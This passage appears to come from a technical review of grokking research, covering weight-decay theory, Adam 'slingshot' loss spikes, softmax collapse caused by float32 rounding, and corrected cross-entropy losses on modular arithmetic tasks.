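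Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties. They used the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute values of the weights), which favors solutions with many weights at zero, and the nuclear norm, which favors low-rank weight matrices. Networks trained on addition modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the ℓ₁ penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased while the network generalized, which is further evidence that generalization does not require this norm to fall.

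Notsawo and colleagues also prove, under a condition on the loss near the starting point, that training has two phases. The network first fits the data while staying near its starting weights. The penalty then takes over and reaches a low value after a number of additional steps proportional to

1 / (learning rate × penalty strength).

This resembles the *Omnigrok* formula, but it applies to any suitable penalty. It gives the time to generalize only if a low value of that penalty correlates with generalization.

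Their clearest example that a falling norm is not sufficient for generalization is a problem called sparse recovery. The task is to find a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an ℓ₁ penalty, the model fits the measurements early and finds the correct list much later. With large initial weights and ordinary weight decay, the norm falls and the error on the unknown list drops abruptly, but the model never finds the correct list, because weight decay favors many small numbers over a few large ones. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding".

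### What the theorems establish

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Kaifeng Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) begins with an objection to the Goldilocks zone. In many common networks, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales all the outputs by a common positive factor, so the largest logit stays the largest and the network gives the same answers. Any set of answers possible at one norm is therefore possible at every norm, and the effect of the norm must come from how training proceeds.

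They analyze networks with this scaling property, L, the power by which outputs grow, being fixed by the design. The weights start at a large scale α, weight decay λ is small, and the initial output is zero. Early in training, the weights shrink but their direction hardly changes:

θ(t) ≈ α e^(−λt) θ_init

The output contains a factor of (α e^(−λt))^L. While this factor is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, so training remains lazy even though the norm is falling. The factor stops being large when α e^(−λt) comes down to about 1, which happens at

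t ≈ (log α) / λ.

Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues prove that the network behaves like a kernel method until shortly before this time and stops doing so soon after. The formula has the same form as the one in *Omnigrok*, but here the falling norm matters because it ends lazy training. The proof assumes continuous-time training and smooth networks, which excludes the ReLU activation function used in their modular addition experiment. It also shows only that the later solution meets a necessary, but not sufficient, condition for having the smallest norm among solutions that fit the data.

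Their sparse classification example shows why the later solution may generalize. Only 3 of 100,000 inputs determine the label. Each effective weight in their network is a difference of two squared parameters, u² − v², so keeping the sum of squared parameters small also keeps the sum of absolute effective weights small. Weight decay therefore favors solutions that use few inputs, unlike in Notsawo and colleagues' single-layer model. In the experiment, the network grokked with 256 training examples.

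The same process can lower test accuracy when the data is different. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues constructed a task that suits the early solution, and test accuracy reached 100% but later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". A theorem about norm reduction therefore explains generalization only on tasks where low-norm solutions generalize.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) give a reason why lazy training fails on modular addition. They consider models that treat the numbers as interchangeable symbols, so that relabeling the numbers relabels the predictions. In the lazy regime, such a model must train on at least a fixed fraction of the addition table to achieve a small error. By contrast, two-layer networks with a quadratic activation can generalize from far fewer examples if they fit the training data and no weight is too large. Many experiments train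 on 30% or 50% of the table, so the lower bound applies to them only if the required fraction is larger. The analysis doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches a low-norm solution that generalizes, though Mohamadi and colleagues found such solutions in experiments.

Boursier and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe the weight settings with zero training loss as a surface. Training quickly reaches this surface near the lazy solution, and weight decay then moves the network slowly along it toward a smaller norm, over a time of order 1/λ. The result covers a broad class of smooth losses but does not prove that the first solution generalizes badly or that the later one generalizes well. Yuandong Tian (2026), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, finds a similar sequence in two-layer networks, where the top layer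 first fits the data using random features and useful features develop afterward.

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran prove every stage for a much simpler model, ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model has more parameters than training examples, so in some directions its parameters can change without affecting any training prediction. The training loss exerts no force in those directions. Each step only multiplies the parameters there by

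1 − ηλ,

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Their random starting values do no harm on the training data but spoil predictions on new examples, and weight decay takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to remove them. Xu, Vardi and Safran prove that the training error falls early, that the test error stays high long afterward, and that it eventually becomes small. Weaker weight decay can make the delay as long as one likes.

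The features in this model never change, so a delay can occur without a move from lazy to rich training. The proof requires enough training examples for the low-norm solution to be accurate. In the simplest case, the correct answer is always zero, so the solution with the smallest norm is exactly right. Notsawo and colleagues' sparse recovery problem is also linear, and weight decay also reduces the norm of the solution, but the low-norm solution to that problem is wrong.

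## Slingshots and numerical precision

Theories that rely on weight decay cannot explain Power and colleagues' million-step run, which used none. Kumar and colleagues' lazy-to-rich account covers some runs without weight decay, but those runs used squared error. The million-step run used cross-entropy loss, and plain gradient descent on that loss becomes extremely slow without weight decay.

Once a network has fitted its training data, the gradient shrinks as the logits grow. In a simple linear model, the margin m by which the correct logit exceeds the others grows at a rate proportional to e^(−m). After training time t, the margin is therefore roughly ln t, so doubling it requires squaring the training time.

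Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues measured how long generalization takes in this situation. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 without weight decay, raising the learning rate as the loss fell so that the run could cover very long training times. Test accuracy climbed from about zero to 100% between time 10¹⁰⁰ and time 10^(10,000), where time is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Hanqing Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for an estimate that gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. That reading is loose, because 10¹⁰⁰ is the time at which accuracy starts to rise, not a number of steps. At a fixed learning rate of 0.002, which Lyu's team used in its runs with weight decay, reaching that time would take 5 × 10¹⁰² steps.

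Power and colleagues' network needed only a million steps to generalize. They trained it with Adam, whose steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradients, so later researchers looked for the explanation in the optimizer.

### The slingshot cycle

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, repeated the division experiment with Adam and no weight decay. They tracked the norm of the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits, and found a repeating cycle:

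1. After the network has fitted the training data, the last-layer weights grow rapidly. The training loss stays low and the features hardly change.
2. The network suddenly gets some training examples wrong, and the training loss spikes.
3. The last-layer norm levels off while the features change quickly. Validation accuracy often jumps at this point.
4. The loss falls again, and the weights resume their growth.

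They called this cycle a slingshot. With no explicit regularization, grokking almost never occurred without slingshots. They saw both slingshots and generalization on all 18 additional arithmetic datasets they tried.

They also changed the optimizer. Adam's step for each parameter is

η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m̂ a running average of the gradient, v̂ a running average of its square, and ε a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. With larger values of ε, slingshots became rarer and grokking came later. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale its steps in this way, produced neither slingshots nor generalization in 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates.

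These experiments don't isolate the effect of the slingshots. A larger ε also shrinks Adam's steps once the gradients are small. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, the step is 91% of the learning rate when ε is 10⁻⁸ but only 1% when ε is 10⁻⁵. SGD's steps shrink with the gradient too. Raising ε or switching to SGD could therefore have prevented generalization just by slowing training, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports cases in which a large ε did stop learning in this way.

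Thilak and colleagues suggested that the weights grow until the loss surface curves too sharply for Adam's steps, which then move the weights abruptly into a different region. For a bowl-shaped loss and a simplified version of Adam, they showed that training always converges if the curvature is below 2ε/η. With their learning rate (η) of 0.001, that limit is 0.00002 when ε is 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 when ε is 10⁻⁵, which would explain why a larger ε removes the slingshots. The curvature along the path of training peaked when the norm stopped growing, but this peak could be a cause or a result of the spike, and they acknowledged that they had no satisfactory theory.

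Grokking does not require slingshots, because networks trained with weight decay grok without them. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* credits Nanda and colleagues with showing this, and some of Thilak and colleagues' results support it. With suitable weight decay, their division network generalized much sooner and showed no clear slingshots. When they instead fixed the size of the last layer's weights and inputs, training stayed stable and validation accuracy still rose late.

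### Softmax collapse

The better-supported explanation involves rounding error. In float32, a common format for training, a number has about seven significant digits, so adding 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues showed that this kind of rounding can stop a network from grokking, and they named the error softmax collapse.

Let the logit margin m be the correct answer's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. The correct answer then has probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and standard software computes the gradient for its logit as

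1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1.

The exact value is close to −e^(−m), which is tiny but not zero. But once m passes about 16.6 in float32, e^(−m) is below 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds 1 + e^(−m) to 1 and the gradient becomes exactly zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives this threshold, along with 36.7 for the more precise float64 format and 5.5 for the coarser bf16. Hanqing Liu and colleagues put the float32 threshold at about 16, using a slightly different rounding condition. The gradients for the wrong answers are not affected because the software does not compute them by subtracting from 1.

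Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted how many training examples had collapsed. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in. With less training data, the network became confident sooner and collapsed sooner, sometimes before test accuracy rose at all. This may be why Nanda and colleagues, who trained on only 30% of the table, saw no grokking without weight decay or another penalty.

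Several interventions support the idea that collapse stops generalization:

- Computing the softmax in float64 delayed collapse and let test accuracy rise further, but it did not produce grokking on the smallest training set, 40% of the table.
- Setting the correct answers' gradients to zero by hand, in a network that was in the middle of generalizing, stopped its progress.
- Replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly, which they called StableMax, produced grokking on that 40% training set without weight decay. The weight norm rose substantially as it did so.

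StableMax changes the rounding, but it also makes the gradients shrink far more slowly as the logits grow, so its success does not show that rounding alone was preventing generalization.

Prieto and colleagues also asked why the logits become so large. They found that after a network has fitted the training data, most of the gradient points in a direction that scales up all the logits together, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Their optimizer, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient parallel to the current weights. With it, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a long period of memorization first. In their account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the same scaling.

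Softmax collapse therefore explains why some networks never grok without weight decay. But collapse stops learning, while slingshots often accompany a jump in accuracy, so it at first seems to make slingshots harder to understand. Prieto and colleagues suggested that slingshots might rescue a network from full collapse, but left open whether collapse causes them.

### From a rounding error to a loss spike

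Hanqing Liu and colleagues argue that it does. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits add up to zero because the upward push on the correct answer balances the downward push on the wrong ones. Collapse removes the upward push, so the gradients instead add up to r, the small total probability that the network still gives to wrong answers.

Each possible answer has its own row of weights in the last layer. With K answers, the average of these rows, W, now drifts at every step by

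ΔW = −(η r / K) × μ,

where μ is the average feature vector that the last layer receives. The drift points away from μ. Once W is no longer zero, the remaining gradients push the features away from W in turn, so W and μ grow in opposite directions and each speeds up the other. Under idealized assumptions about how the features are arranged, Hanqing Liu and colleagues prove that both grow exponentially. This accounts for the rapid growth at the start of each slingshot.

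The growth is harmless at first, because lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. But examples with larger r move faster. Eventually the margins of some fall back below the threshold, and the correct-answer gradients for those examples suddenly return. By then Adam has been processing almost nothing but tiny gradients, so the denominator in its formula is very small.

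Hanqing Liu and colleagues estimate the size of the resulting step for a single parameter. The gradient jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the learning rate is 0.001, and Adam gives the new gradient a weight of 0.1 in m̂ and 0.05 in v̂:

m̂ = 0.9 × (3 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.1 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v̂ = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

step ≈ 0.001 × 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

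In the trained network, the last-layer updates at the spike did cluster around plus and minus 4 × 10⁻⁴. So many weights moved this far at once that the predictions became almost random. The estimate explains less well why updates were so much smaller just before the spike. They averaged about 10⁻⁵, whereas the formula gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹.

The interventions are stronger evidence than the estimate. Computing only the loss in float64, with the weights still in float32, eliminated the spikes. Forcing the gradients to sum to zero, without changing the precision, also eliminated them. The first spike did not require Adam. When the researchers switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 after the loss had reached zero, a spike still came at about the same time, though the network never recovered from it.

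These results also count against the curvature hypothesis. Hanqing Liu and colleagues prove that under cross-entropy loss, curvature tends to zero as the network's predictions approach certainty. This does not rule out the hypothesis, because Adam's small denominators also lower the curvature at which training becomes unstable. A test on a narrow network provides stronger evidence. In float32, loss spikes occurred both early and late in training. Switching to float64 eliminated the late spikes but not the early ones, which is expected if curvature caused the early ones.

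Slingshots are rare in ordinary training. Weight decay usually keeps the margins below the threshold, and noise from small-batch training makes it unlikely that all the examples collapse together. Hanqing Liu and colleagues name modular arithmetic as an exception because its data are highly structured and almost free of noise.

### Correcting the loss

The slingshots disappeared when Barron and colleagues removed the rounding error without changing the loss function or the number format, which is a cleaner test than StableMax. Their code computes the gradient for the correct logit as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), which equals the standard expression in exact arithmetic but never subtracts 1 from a number close to 1.

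With weight decay, the correction improved grokking. On addition modulo 31, a one-layer transformer trained with the corrected loss averaged 100% test accuracy, compared with 94% for the standard loss, and it grokked sooner from all five random starting points. Barron and colleagues also worked out why the standard loss fails here. Weight decay and Adam's shrinking steps balance at a margin of about ln(1/ε). For the default ε of 10⁻⁸, that margin is 18.4, just above the float32 threshold, so rounding error sets in before the network reaches that balance. With ε at 10⁻⁷, the margin is 16.1, and the spikes do not occur.

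The damage was greater for a two-layer network learning a² + b² modulo 97 with neither weight decay nor layer normalization, which rescales each example's features to a standard size. With the standard loss, test accuracy had reached 61% when the margin hit the threshold at around step 1,250. A single spike then cut it to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy followed the same path up to that point and then continued to 85%. This experiment used an ε of 10⁻¹⁶, far below the default, so Adam could take much larger steps when the gradients returned.

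Removing the spikes is not enough if the gradients remain wrong. Hanqing Liu and colleagues forced the gradients to add up to zero, but this restores only a small part of the correct answer's missing gradient. In Barron and colleagues' tests on addition modulo 31, the method reached 98% accuracy at the default ε but stayed below 50% when ε was 10⁻¹² or less.

### Why accuracy sometimes jumps with a spike

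Rounding error is now known to trigger slingshots under cross-entropy loss, because correcting it removes them. Similar spikes may have other triggers. A LessWrong post, *the slingshot helps with learning*, describes them with hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the answers are right by a sufficient margin. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until some answers no longer meet the margin, and the gradient returns after the optimizer's denominator has decayed. The gradient also vanishes and returns under cross-entropy.

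Researchers disagree about why spikes accompany gains in some runs. In Hanqing Liu and colleagues' division experiment, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They think the spikes knock the network out of its current solution and may help it reach a flatter one that generalizes better, but they report no measurements of flatness to support this.

The LessWrong post provides a partial test. Its author trained 100 small networks with weight decay to find which 3 of 40 input bits determine an answer. The median change in the logarithm of the test loss was −0.438 across a slingshot and −0.039 over an equally long stretch of ordinary training. Jumps of the same size in random directions gave −0.369, which was not significantly different from the slingshot result. This fits the idea that a large perturbation helps, whatever its direction. The author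 also estimated the complexity of the solution in one run and found that it fell after the slingshot.

Barron and colleagues suggest instead that spikes accidentally lower the effective learning rate. In a network with layer normalization before its output, enlarging the earlier weights does not change the logits. But a step of a given size turns a large weight vector less than a small one, so the effective learning rate is proportional to the learning rate η divided by the weight norm. Each spike increases the norm, so later steps change the weights' direction less. If weight decay already controls the norm, or if there is no layer normalization, the spike only does damage.

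The learning-rate account predicts when spikes should hurt, and both of Barron and colleagues' examples of harm fit it. Their evidence for the benefit, however, is an argument about layer normalization rather than an experiment on a network that has it. The account also doesn't easily explain the LessWrong result, where spikes lowered the test loss of a simple network trained with weight decay. The perturbation account explains that result, but not why a spike should make another network lose most of its accuracy. Training Thilak and colleagues' network with the corrected loss, with and without a planned reduction in the learning rate, would help distinguish between the two accounts.
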